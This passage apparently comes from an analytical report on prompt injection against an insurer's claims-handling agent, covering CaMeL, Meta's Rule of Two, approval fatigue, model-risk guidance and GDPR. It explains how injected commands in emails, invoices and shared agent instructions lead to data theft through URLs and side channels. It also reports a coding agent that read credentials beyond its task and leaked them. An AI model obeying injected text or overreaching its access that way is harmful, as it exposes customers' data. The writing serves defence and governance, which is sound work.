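A command hidden in the invoice reaches only the quarantined model. It can falsify the amount, and the handler may then reimburse the wrong sum, but it can't add a step to the program or put Keller's diagnosis into a web address. Willison quotes the researchers' claim of "strong guarantees against unintended actions and data exfiltration", and says CaMeL is the first defence he has seen that comes with such a claim. But the researchers also write that prompt injection is not fully solved. The insurer has to write and update the policies, and a careless policy could permit a transfer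 it should block.

Even with good policies, a program can leak information through the actions it takes. In Dongol's example, a program sends an outsider a 1 or a 0, depending on the quarantined model's answer. Neither digit is confidential, so both pass the check. But if an injected command makes the answer depend on a private fact, the digit reveals that fact. CaMeL has a stricter mode designed to prevent this leak, but Dongol did not model that mode.

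A larger gap appears when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked three CaMeL agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One agent read the applicant database, in which the researchers had planted a command. The coordinating agent put the resulting summary into its instructions to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the planted command as part of its user's request and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules, but text that was untrusted in one agent became trusted when it was passed to the next.

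The researchers fixed this by passing instructions and data between agents separately. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0% with the fix. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so for the strongest models, any benefit from CaMeL would have to come from stopping attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also tested CaMeL on 112 professional tasks. It reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The fix reduced the share by another 3.2 points on average. A likely reason for much of the loss is that the privileged model has to write a program for data it hasn't seen, so it can't change its approach in response to an unexpected invoice. The researchers ran CaMeL without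 policies on data transfers, so the insurer, which would need such policies, might see a larger drop in completed tasks.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler guide for developers. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of three properties in a session:

- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
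- it can change things or communicate with the outside world

An agent that needs all three should not work without human approval or another reliable check. The rule resembles Willison's three conditions for data theft but is broader, because it also covers changes to records, such as replacing Keller's bank details.

The claims assistant has all three properties. It needs to read strangers' emails and access customer data to be of any use for claims, so the third property is the one to restrict. The email agent in Meta's example keeps the first two but may write only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft.

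An agent can sometimes switch between combinations. Meta describes an agent that first uses the internet without private data, then permanently loses its outside connection before it opens internal systems. The assistant could look up the exchange rate first and read Keller's file afterwards. Dongol's result on timing adds the condition that the agent must hold nothing confidential at the start. The handler's question already names Keller and her physiotherapy, so an attacker could use a malicious currency page to steal those details before the switch.

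Meta says the rule doesn't cover, among other things, the agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges or misinformation in its answers. Access to one file counts the same as access to 40,000 under the rule, which Meta presents as a supplement to least privilege. Long-term memory can also carry a command into a later session in which the agent has different properties. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't suit some popular uses, such as agents that run in the background, where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective.

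### Human approval

A handler can stop the assistant if she sees that it is about to send Keller's file to an unknown address. She needs no special training to notice this, and she has information about the claim that a filter lacks. But she can judge only what the software shows her. OpenAI's guide recommends showing the proposed effect, the data affected and the destination. It also points out that approval before sending doesn't undo the reading of sensitive data or prevent the data from leaving by another permitted route.

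Approval should also cover only one exact action. Suppose the handler approves a reply to Keller, and the software treats this as permission to send the next email, whatever it contains. Dongol shows that an injected command can use up the permission first and send private data to the attacker. If the permission covers only the exact message that the handler approved, the attacker can learn nothing from the content of the assistant's messages, though their timing might still reveal something.

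People also pay less attention as requests accumulate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so to test attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

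The testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own work. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, because it was replacing manual approval with an automated classifier. But a claims handler who answers dozens of requests a day would be similarly tempted to click without reading.

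The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, so it looks like a better check on routine steps than a tired person, but it still let 11% through. According to OpenAI's guide, checks that only offer advice should never be the sole protection against something that must not happen automatically. The insurer could use a classifier to check routine steps, block all transfers to unknown recipients, and save the handler's attention for the few cases that need an exception. Anthropic's data gives this approach some support. Users rejected 39% of the plans that its agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests, although they may have had more ordinary reasons to disagree with a plan.

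### The cost of strict designs

People buy agents to do work that nobody has planned in detail, and most of the strict designs restrict that kind of work. An agent that has to decide its steps before reading an email can't respond freely to what the email says. Heavy restrictions can also make a company less secure. OpenAI warns that controls that obstruct legitimate work push staff towards less controlled tools. For example, a frustrated handler might paste Keller's emails into a public chatbot.

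Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that agents that follow their designs can't carry out arbitrary tasks. They doubt that any general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they ask which useful agents a company can build safely today. This approach suits the claims department, because most of its questions concern invoices, cover and payments, and a fixed plan can handle many of them. In a simple test by Rahman and Kim, an agent that separated planning from reading still completed 90% of its summaries, though its plan didn't depend on what the page contained. Peters-Gill and colleagues found smaller losses for the strongest models, which also suggests that the losses will shrink as models improve.

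The reply works less well when the email determines the task. If Keller asks the insurer by email to send her treatment plan to a new physiotherapist, CaMeL's privileged model can't read her request. The handler has to read the email, decide that it is genuine and tell the assistant what to send and to whom. This leaves the handler doing most of the work. If the insurer wants the assistant to act on such emails alone, it has to rely on the model's judgement again, and the best assurance it can get is a low attack success rate.

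## When a security flaw counts as model risk

If a stranger's email makes the claims assistant send out Ms Keller's diagnosis, an AI safety researcher and a bank supervisor might both call this "model risk" but mean different things. The researcher means model-safety risk, the risk that a model acts against the intentions of its user or operator and causes harm. The supervisor means the risk that a company suffers because it relied on a model's wrong output or used a model for something it wasn't fit for.

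Companies often decide which team handles a flaw by whether they classify it as a security problem or a model risk. A security team finds and fixes vulnerabilities, while a model-risk team checks whether a model is good enough for its job, both before and during its use. An agent that leaks data needs both kinds of work.

### What bank supervisors mean

The standard definition of model risk in US banking comes from *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance never applied to the insurer, which isn't a bank, but bank supervisors have long had to think about unreliable models.

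SR 11-7 defines a model as a method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". A typical example is a program that estimates how likely a borrower is to default. Model risk is the possibility of harm when a bank bases decisions on "incorrect or misused" results from a model. It arises mainly when the model contains fundamental errors, or when people use it inappropriately or misunderstand its limits.

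The Federal Reserve divided the management of this risk into three parts. In development, the bank states the model's purpose, tests the model and documents it. In validation, people with no stake in the result examine the model's design, monitor it in use and compare its outputs with what happened. This includes a review at least once a year. Governance covers the policies, the inventory of models and the responsibilities of the board and senior managers. Throughout, the bank needs "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed people with enough influence to get a model changed.

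A loan-default model that performs badly in a recession poses model risk in the supervisory sense, even though it hasn't acted against its user's intentions. The leak of Keller's diagnosis is clearly a case of model-safety risk, but it fits the 2011 definition awkwardly because a request to open a web address isn't a quantitative estimate. The insurer uses the language model's text, not the probabilities the model calculates for each possible next token. Those probabilities are arguably quantitative estimates, but counting them would extend the definition to every chatbot, including those that only draft greetings.

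The definition also assumes that a person reads an output and then decides what to do. When the assistant opens a web address by itself, the human decision came months earlier, when somebody at the insurer allowed it to open addresses without approval.

The word "misused" fits better, though the Federal Reserve meant misuse by the bank itself, not by attackers. An insurer may be using a model beyond its known limits if it lets the model read strangers' emails when nobody can guarantee that the model will ignore commands in them. In that case, the insurer has a model-risk problem even before an attacker emails it.

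### Is the model at fault?

There are three partly correct arguments for classifying prompt injection as a model risk: the model took the harmful step, another model might have refused, and testing the model can reveal the weakness.

The model only writes a request, which ordinary software carries out with permissions that the insurer granted. If the assistant had no access to Keller's file, or no way to send data out, the same request would do no harm. The main reason to doubt that the flaw is a model risk is that the permissions and the means of sending data out belong to the system around the model.

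Some of the permissions had a good purpose, which is a reason to blame the model for the leak rather than the permissions. The handler needs the assistant to open Keller's file, but nobody needs it to obey a stranger. A weaker argument is that the permissions were the same on all the days when nothing leaked. The model was also the same on those days, and only the email was new.

This reply covers only the access that the task required. The assistant did not need access to thousands of other customers' files, and it did not need to open web pages to find exchange rates. It seems fair to blame the model for following the email, and to blame the insurer for allowing unnecessary access that increased the damage the email could cause.

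The point about other models has good evidence behind it, since success rates in PromptArmor's FrontierBreach test differed enormously from one model to another. But the same reasoning can be used against the system. If the insurer keeps the model and removes every route out, the theft also stops. A fair test therefore has to try both changes, first a more resistant model in the same system and then the same model in a more restrictive system:

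| Failure | Would a more resistant model prevent it? | Would a more restrictive system prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| An email makes Copilot send out data (EchoLeak) | Yes | Yes |
| Copilot's software treats text in an attacker's link as the user's request (SearchLeak) | Probably not | Yes |
| Hidden text makes the claims assistant misstate Keller's cover | Yes | Mostly not |

EchoLeak was a failure of both the model and the system. SearchLeak was hardly a model risk in the safety sense, because the model did what its user appeared to want. The misstated cover is close to a pure model risk. Permissions don't help much to prevent it, since the assistant has to read the email and answer the handler. This failure also best fits the supervisors' definition of model risk, because the handler may make a wrong decision based on a wrong output.

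Testing reveals a model's susceptibility to attack, but testing the model alone misses flaws elsewhere in the system, such as the gap in Copilot's link filter. A good result also can't prove that a model is safe, as Rahman and Kim's reworded attacks on GPT-4o showed.

Supervisory practice addresses both problems reasonably well. The Federal Reserve wanted banks to validate all of a model's components, including its inputs and outputs, against the intended business use. For the insurer, this would mean testing the whole assistant with the insurer's own permissions and filters. The Federal Reserve also accepted that validation is sometimes weak. In those cases, it advised managers to pay more attention to the model's limitations and to consider restrictions on its use or "other compensating controls", a category that covers narrow permissions.

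The objection about permissions is therefore much weaker against the supervisory sense of model risk than against the safety sense, because supervisors already count how a company uses a model as part of the risk. In the safety sense, the question is whether the model itself behaved badly, and answering it means setting the permissions aside.

Back-testing is a supervisory tool that works poorly for prompt injection. A bank back-tests a default model by comparing the model's forecasts with the loans that went bad. An insurer may never learn that its AI agent leaked data, so it has no reliable record for comparison. Past results are also a poor guide when an attacker can choose the next input.

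### Hard cases

A model can leak secrets with no attacker involved. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, describes a coding assistant that couldn't find a configuration file during a routine code review. It instead read all of the computer's variables, stored settings that often include passwords, and leaked live passwords. It also repeatedly read entire configuration files, over ten sessions, and the leaked material included access tokens for HR systems.

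This looks like model-safety risk without prompt injection. The assistant was trying to finish its task but went far beyond what the task needed. A test with malicious emails would never have exposed the problem. The system contributed too, because somebody had left working passwords where the assistant could read them. The number of sessions matters because an agent may start each one with no record of an earlier warning, whereas a human programmer told off after the first leak would probably remember. The assistant reportedly admitted the leak, but that is weak evidence because a model's account of its earlier actions is more generated text, and an investigator would still need the logs.

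Now suppose that a stranger's email tells the claims assistant to send Keller's diagnosis to the stranger's website. The assistant tries, but a network rule blocks the request because the website isn't on the approved list. No data leaves, so there is no theft to report. A test that counts only leaks would record this as a success for the defence, which is accurate for the system as a whole.

The model still failed, just as it would have if the diagnosis had leaked. The insurer would be unwise to ignore this failure, because the next attacker may use an approved service that relays requests, as in EchoLeak, or a colleague may add a site to the list of approved sites for an unrelated reason. The blocked request is also unusually good evidence, because it shows that a real email got into the prompt and that the model followed its instructions. The insurer can pass the email to its vendor and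 use it in later tests, but only if someone reads the log of blocked requests and can tell an attack from an ordinary broken link.

The clearest case of model risk is a silent update. The insurer tests its assistant in March and is satisfied. In April the developer updates the model, and the vendor tells nobody. Attacks that used to fail now work. The permissions, filters and emails are the same as before, so the extra risk must come from the model.

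Good validation can also give false comfort when a vendor updates its model. Updates usually seem to make models more resistant to attacks, but this isn't guaranteed, and the insurer might not notice a change for the worse even if it repeats its tests. Suppose an update raises the success rate of its test emails from 1% to 3%. With 100 test emails, there is about a one-in-five chance that at most one succeeds, in which case the insurer would conclude that nothing has changed. With 1,000, it can expect about 30 successes instead of 10, which is hard to miss. If the results do get worse, the insurer may be unable to tell whether the model or one of the vendor's filters has changed, since it sees only the finished product. It could ask the vendor for notice of every model change, or for the right to stay on a tested version until it has tested the next one.

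### The April 2026 guidance

On April 17, 2026, three US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Generative AI is AI that produces text, images or other content, so the exclusion covers the kind of model that runs the claims assistant.

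A prompt injection flaw in a bank's agent therefore falls formally outside this guidance, regardless of the arguments about fault. The agencies limited what the document covers without finding that agents carry no model risk.

The definitions have also become narrower. According to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Orrick, a model now has to be "complex", and methods that apply only mathematical theories no longer count. Model risk now means the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. The 2011 definition had no such limit and listed damage to a bank's reputation as one possible result. If a bank leaked a customer's medical details, the new definition would count the harm to the customer only to the extent that it cost the bank money.

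Some of the new text would suit agents well, although it applies only to the conventional models that remain in scope. The Federal Reserve writes that even a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high model risk "if it is misapplied or misused". It also expects banks to keep checking that a vendor's model remains fit for purpose, even when the vendor won't disclose its code or data, which is sensible advice for anyone worried about silent updates.

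Banks still have to manage the risks of AI agents. Under the same footnote, they are to use their general risk management and governance practices to choose controls for excluded tools. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that these tools are not exempt from supervisors' expectations. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* makes the same argument, calling the footnote "not a reprieve". Both are right about the text, but general practices give a bank little help in deciding, for example, how many malicious emails to test. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out agentic AI for themselves.

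The guidance isn't binding. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. The agencies can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. In its accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (Bulletin 2026-13), the OCC announced that the agencies would ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

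State supervisors, who oversee about 79% of US banks, acted before the OCC did. In September, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that their umbrella group had published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

On November 4, 2026, the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54), a framework for its own examiners. The OCC took the term from an executive order and applies it to everything the law previously called artificial intelligence, which includes the claims assistant. The title is misleading for readers who know the term from AI safety, where it means a system far more capable than humans.

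The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as "a separate and distinct risk category". In its view, AI can create, amplify or change risks that banks already manage, such as operational, compliance and credit risk. A leak through an agent would then be an operational failure, and perhaps a compliance failure, that AI contributed to. A flaw like EchoLeak would fall under at least three of the framework's sixteen components.

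The April guidance excluded agents from model-risk practice, and the framework's model-risk component partly brings them back. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), some model-risk principles "may be instructive" for development, validation and monitoring. A bank may adjust how often it does this work and how independent the reviewers are, depending on the consequences of failure and how quickly the system changes. The OCC specifically mentions reliance on third-party or continuously updated models, and recognises that the same input can produce different outputs.

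In their cybersecurity work, banks may treat the breadth of an agent's permissions and tool access as part of its attack surface (everything an attacker could try to exploit). This is consistent with the objection that permissions belong to the system. Other cybersecurity controls include managing identities and access, protecting the integrity of data and models, and responding to incidents.

The OCC groups vendor risk with testing, documentation and internal audit under assurance, which is meant to provide evidence that controls "continue to operate effectively". This matters for silent updates, since a vendor's test report on an earlier version is poor evidence about the updated model.

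The framework also illustrates how a bank could sort its uses of AI into risk tiers. The OCC suggests basing the tier on the potential consequences, how much agency the bank has given the system and how closely people supervise it, rather than on technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster lists other factors, including whether an action can be reversed, how sensitive the data is and how broad the permissions are. A bank that used something like the claims assistant would probably have to put it in a high-risk tier, because the assistant handles health data, can open thousands of files and can't take back a diagnosis it has sent.

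These factors don't include attack success rates. That seems defensible, because a low rate on last month's tests may not hold, whereas the bank knows what its agent is allowed to do. But the bank still needs the model-risk component, because if it looked only at consequences, it would have no reason to prefer a model that resists 98% of attacks to one that resists 9%.

The framework creates no new expectations or enforceable standards for banks, and most of its advice describes only what a bank "may" do. Still, it shows banks what an examiner is likely to ask about, and lawyers have started to advise them accordingly. PYMNTS's *What Banks Can Do to Prepare for OCC Scrutiny of AI* (2026) reports the advice of Alexander D. Boyd, a lawyer at Polsinelli, that banks should document what their AI tools are allowed to do, what customer data the tools can reach and who can shut them down. These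 are all facts about the system, which a bank can establish without knowing how the model works.

Under the OCC's approach, banks don't have to settle whether a leak is a model problem or a security problem. But a flaw that falls under several headings can end up with no owner. The model-risk team may assume that the security team has tested the assistant against malicious emails, while the security team assumes that validation covered this. To address this, the framework's governance component suggests that banks name an accountable executive and an owner for each use of AI. The insurer could do the same, although it answers to insurance supervisors and, in Europe, to EU financial rules on technology risk.

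## When a leak becomes a breach of data protection law

If a stranger's email makes the claims assistant send him Ms Keller's diagnosis, the insurer has suffered a personal data breach but hasn't necessarily broken the law. Article 4(12) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure of the data or access to it. Lawyers call a violation of the GDPR itself an infringement.

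The definition of a breach covers more than theft. If injected text makes the assistant replace the bank account on Keller's file, the insurer has a breach even though no data has left, because somebody has altered it unlawfully. An assistant that sends a file to the wrong clinic by mistake also causes a breach. A company has only a weak argument that nobody broke through its security because the assistant used a claims handler's valid permissions. The insurer gave the handler those permissions to process claims, and nobody authorised a disclosure to the stranger.

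### What the GDPR requires

The GDPR requires companies to protect personal data before anything goes wrong and to report breaches afterwards:

| Article | Duty | Application to the claims assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 5(1)(f) | Keep personal data appropriately secure (integrity and confidentiality) | Strangers must not be able to obtain or change customers' data through it |
| 25 | Build data protection into the design, and by default use only the data each purpose needs | A question about one invoice should not open up every customer file |
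| 28 | Use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, under a contract | The insurer has to check the vendor's security before buying |
| 32 | Take security measures appropriate to the risk | Limits on permissions and outgoing requests, and regular tests |
| 33 | Notify the regulator of a breach unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | A leaked diagnosis normally requires notification |
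| 34 | Tell the people affected if the risk to them is likely to be high | Keller should hear about the leak from the insurer |
| 35 | Assess the impact in advance if the processing is likely to pose a high risk | The insurer has to assess the assistant before using it |

The insurer almost certainly needs an impact assessment, because Article 35 specifically mentions large-scale processing of health data. According to *Agentic artificial intelligence*, the February 2026 guidance from the Spanish regulator AEPD, using an agent doesn't always require an assessment, but a company that already has one for the work should review it.

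The AEPD illustrates the duty to use no more data than necessary with an employer who wants to know whether one employee is on the guest list for an event. The employer could download the whole list or just ask the organiser about that employee. An assistant that can search 40,000 customer files to answer a question about one invoice is like the employer who downloads the list, and that access could infringe the GDPR even if nothing leaks.

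### Controller and processor

The insurer is the controller because it decides why and how to use Keller's data, including whether to use an agent for her claim. The vendor is a processor, a party that handles personal data on the controller's behalf. The model developer, which hosts the model for the vendor, is normally a sub-processor.

These roles depend on what each company does with the data. If the insurer ran a downloaded model on its own computers, the developer would receive no personal data and so would have no role. If the developer used Keller's emails to train its next model for its own benefit, it would become a controller for that use and would need its own legal basis.

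The Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), published on December 4, concerns training models on private messages that AI agents can read. The commission is the lead EU regulator for some global technology companies. Several of them had planned to do this training and have now promised not to.

According to the Irish statement, which isn't about security, people who write to an agent's user probably don't know that an agent may read their messages. Keller's emails might mention her sister's illness, for example. So a leak could affect people who have never been the insurer's customers, and the insurer might have to find and inform them too.

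AEPD also says that an outside website contacted by an agent has no role under data protection law if it only supplies something like the value of a financial asset and can't link the request to a person. The currency page meets these conditions as long as the assistant asks only for an exchange rate. If an injected command adds Keller's diagnosis to the address, the website's owner receives health data they have no right to.

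The agent has no legal role. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, treats agents as a technical means of processing data, however independently they work, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington. The ICO, the UK regulator, also writes that agents "are not and should not be considered as legal entities", even if organisations try to blame them for errors.

Article 32 applies to processors as well as controllers, so the vendor may also have infringed the GDPR if Keller's diagnosis left through a gap in the vendor's link filter. The assistant also acted on a stranger's instructions, while Article 28 requires the vendor to process data only on the insurer's documented instructions. Treating this as a breach by the vendor seems to stretch the rule, which mainly targets processors that decide to use data for something else, and the vendor made no such decision.

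### From the leak to an infringement

After a leak, it is tempting to conclude that the agent leaked personal data, so the company broke the law. In full, the argument runs:

1. The assistant disclosed Keller's diagnosis to someone with no right to it.
2. The GDPR requires the insurer to protect her data with appropriate security measures.
3. If the measures had been appropriate, the disclosure would not have happened.
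4. The insurer therefore failed to take appropriate measures and infringed the GDPR.

A leak can happen despite appropriate security measures, so it does not by itself prove a breach of data protection law. The Court of Justice of the EU confirmed this in case C-340/21 on December 14, 2023. *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024), a note in a data protection law journal, describes the judgment as the Court's first specifically on those requirements.

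The case arose from an intrusion at Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency. In July 2019, the media reported that personal data on millions of people had appeared on the internet, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Cybercrime* (2023). Several hundred of them sued. One woman asked for 1,000 leva, about €510, because she feared that someone might misuse her data, blackmail her or kidnap her. She lost in the first court, partly because she hadn't proved that the agency's security was at fault. The appeal court then asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the GDPR.

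The Court held that a disclosure to outsiders does not by itself prove that a company's security measures were inappropriate. The GDPR requires companies to manage the risk of breaches, not to eliminate it. It also requires a controller to be able to show that its measures comply, and that requirement would be pointless if every breach proved an infringement.

But the Court placed the burden of proof on the controller. The insurer would have to prove that its measures were appropriate, and Keller would not have to work out what was wrong with the assistant's permissions or filters. Although the Bulgarian case was a claim for damages, the Court derived this rule from the GDPR's general duty of accountability, so the insurer should expect a regulator to ask for similar evidence.

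National courts have to examine the measures in detail. They first identify the risks the processing created, and how likely and serious those risks were. They then ask whether the measures suited those risks, given the state of the art, the cost, and the nature and purpose of the processing. They also consider how the company applied the measures, so a good security policy wouldn't help if nobody followed it. An expert's report can't settle the matter automatically, which suggests that a vendor's favourable test results couldn't either.

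The insurer also can't avoid paying damages just because a criminal caused the leak. It has to prove that it was in no way responsible, for example because its own failings had no causal link to the harm. Blaming the model would probably work even less well, because the insurer chose the model as part of its own system, whereas the criminal is an outsider. AEPD warns against blaming the employee who was supposed to supervise the agent, because human supervision doesn't replace the controller's duty to choose and design the system carefully.

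To win damages, Keller would need to show that she had suffered harm. The Court accepted that a well-founded fear of future misuse can count as harm. A diagnosis in a stranger's server log could easily justify such a fear. But if the insurer proved that its measures were appropriate and that it had complied with its other duties, she would receive no compensation under the GDPR, despite the leak.

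A company can also infringe Article 32 without a leak, because the article requires it to have suitable security measures in place. If the insurer gave its assistant access to every file and never tested it with a malicious email, a regulator could object before any attack.

### What is appropriate when no complete fix exists

The insurer could have used narrow permissions and outbound blocking in the system around the model, so it could not validly argue that this system's security was as good as the state of the art allowed. That argument is valid only for the model itself, since no model is certain to resist every malicious email.

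Cost also matters. The insurer could download exchange rates every morning for almost nothing, so it would struggle to justify letting the assistant open any web address. It could more easily justify not rebuilding the assistant on CaMeL, the design that separates planning from reading, because agents built that way complete fewer tasks. A court could reasonably rule either way on the failure to rebuild, especially since the assistant handles health data.

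A stricter view is that no company should connect an agent to health data while the weakness remains. The ICO points out that organisations without full control over an agent's behaviour still decide whether to deploy it and how much risk to tolerate. The AEPD writes that "the use of an AI agent is not a purpose in itself". The insurer can't present the agent's risks as an unavoidable part of processing claims, because its staff could process them without the agent.

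Taken literally, though, the strict view would rule out much more than agents. Companies send health data by email, and employees sometimes send it to the wrong person, but nobody concludes that the GDPR bans email. A better test compares the risk of using the agent with the risk of doing the same work without it. An assistant that can open only one file and can't send anything out may pose less risk than a tired handler, but one with access to 40,000 files and an open web tool probably poses more, because a single malicious email could expose more people than a handler's typical mistake.

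Whether the company could have foreseen the attack also matters. The AEPD's list of threats includes zero-click attacks by email, data theft through image URLs, and commands that take effect only when the agent later summarises or exports something. It also includes attacks in which malicious text passes through several steps until the agent treats it as reliable. After February 2026, an insurer operating in the EU could hardly claim that an attack like EchoLeak was unforeseeable. The ICO describes the threats more generally, for example as attacks that distort an agent's goals or poison its memory.

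AEPD has also adopted a version of Meta's Rule of Two. Meta offered the rule as a guide for developers, but AEPD presents it as a minimum that companies must always meet. Its example is an agent that answers email automatically. AEPD considers the configuration unacceptable if the agent reads messages that may contain attacks, has unrestricted access to sensitive information and acts without supervision.

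The AEPD's version would bar the claims assistant from any unsupervised action that has an effect inside or outside the company, including changing customer records.

The rule isn't law and doesn't bind courts, but the insurer has to prove that its measures were appropriate, which would be harder if it had ignored a regulator's published minimum without a good reason. Following the rule isn't a complete defence either, because AEPD describes it as a starting point that focuses on cybersecurity and leaves out other duties, such as limiting the data an agent uses.

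The AEPD's advice on evidence may be more useful in court. It warns against piling up measures without checking that they work, which it calls "security theatre", and suggests running tests and studying incidents at other organisations. It also tells controllers to assume that failures will happen and plan how to limit the damage. An insurer could follow this advice by testing its assistant with malicious emails, recording the results and explaining why it accepted the remaining risk. It could then show those records to a judge if a later attack succeeded.

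Inside Privacy reports that the Dutch regulator also warned in February 2026 that highly autonomous agents with broad access can create serious security and data protection risks, and that the organisations deploying them remain fully accountable. The Spanish, UK and Dutch documents are guidance and warnings, not rulings on an agent that followed injected instructions. They make clear who is accountable for a leak but don't specify how much protection is enough.

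### When the insurer has to report a breach

A controller has to notify its regulator of a breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. It has to record every breach, including those it doesn't report.

The 72 hours start when the controller becomes aware of the breach, not when the leak occurs. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, considers a controller aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. The controller may first investigate briefly. Processors must inform the controller without undue delay, and the EDPB considers the controller aware once they have done so. If the vendor tells the insurer at 10 a.m. on Tuesday that Keller's diagnosis has leaked, the insurer has until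 10 a.m. on Friday to notify the regulator and can supply missing details later.

apd.cat's *On April 2, the AEPD learned of the leak* (2026) describes a case in which AEPD itself was late. Documents with names, identity numbers and signatures had gone to the wrong person, who formally told AEPD on April 2, 2025. The official notification followed on September 9, more than five months later. There was little doubt about when AEPD became aware, because the recipient had reported the mistake. Leaks through agents can be much less clear.

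Suppose the vendor announces that it has fixed a flaw like EchoLeak and found no sign that anyone exploited it. The insurer has no breach to report, because a vulnerability becomes a breach only if it leads to an event such as the disclosure of personal data. The insurer should still check its own records and ask the vendor how thoroughly it searched, since some attacks leave traces only on the vendor's systems. If the vendor discovers in October that someone stole Keller's file in March, the 72 hours start when the insurer learns of it in October.

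Researchers who test such a flaw on their own copy of the assistant, using invented records, don't cause a breach at the insurer. They would cause one if they emailed the insurer's real assistant and received Keller's diagnosis. Their good intentions might reduce the risk to her, but they would still have no right to the data.

**Data that the agent read but never sent.** Suppose a stranger's email makes the assistant find Keller's diagnosis and put it in a web address, but a network rule blocks the request. This is probably not a breach, because nobody without a right to the data received it. The vendor and the model developer had the diagnosis in the prompt, as their contracts allow. A regulator could disagree and call it unauthorised access, because the assistant opened her file for the stranger's purposes, but even then the risk to Keller would normally be too low to require notification.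 The insurer should keep a note of the event and its reasoning in case the regulator asks.

The answer would change if a domain-name lookup had leaked the diagnosis before the block took effect. It would also change if an employee had built the agent without approval, using a model whose developer had no contract covering the insurer's data. The prompt would then disclose health data to an outside company, even without an attacker.

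**Disclosure to a colleague.** Suppose the assistant's shared memory reveals Keller's treatment to someone in the marketing department. This is a breach, because the definition covers unauthorised access by anyone, including the company's own staff. The insurer's duty to notify depends on the risk. The EDPB accepts that harm may be unlikely if the company can trust the recipient, for example because the employee reports the mistake at once and keeps no copy. The risk would be greater if the employee were Keller's estranged husband, or if 300 employees had seen the information. The insurer becomes aware of the breach once it has confirmed the employee's report, which should normally take hours rather than weeks.

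**Missing logs.** If Keller's diagnosis appears online and only the insurer held it, the insurer knows enough to notify, even if it can't explain how the data got out. The case is harder if the security team finds a malicious email that the assistant retrieved a month ago, but has no record of what the assistant did next. An EDPB example helps somewhat, since it says a company may have to report losing an unencrypted memory stick even if it can't tell whether anyone has read it. But that company knows the stick is gone, whereas the insurer doesn't know whether any data got out.

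The insurer could learn more by sending the same email to a test copy of the assistant with invented records. If the copy leaked data in nine runs out of ten, the insurer could hardly deny that a breach was reasonably certain. If it leaked nothing in 100 runs, the insurer would have a decent case for not notifying, unless the vendor had changed the model or its filters since the original email arrived.

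Poor logs would hurt the insurer if Keller sued, even though they might seem to help a company because it may become aware of leaks much later or not at all. The insurer would have to prove that its security was appropriate without being able to show what its assistant had done.

The reporting rules may change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that in October 2026 the member states agreed on a negotiating position for simplifying data protection and cyber reporting rules. Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) reports that the Council wants longer deadlines and a review of which breaches companies must notify, but that no obligation has changed yet. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council now enters talks with the Parliament and the Commission, known as trilogues.

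### Spain's first notified breach by an AI agent

On September 14, 2026, AEPD announced that it had received its first notification of a data breach carried out with an AI agent. Unlike the claims assistant, this agent was the attacker's tool rather than the victim's own system. In AEPD's *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*, Francisco Pérez Bes, the authority's deputy director, explains that a third party apparently used the agent to link the stages of an attack. The agent logged in to an organisation's system, searched the application for vulnerabilities, and was then able to change personal data and open invoices.

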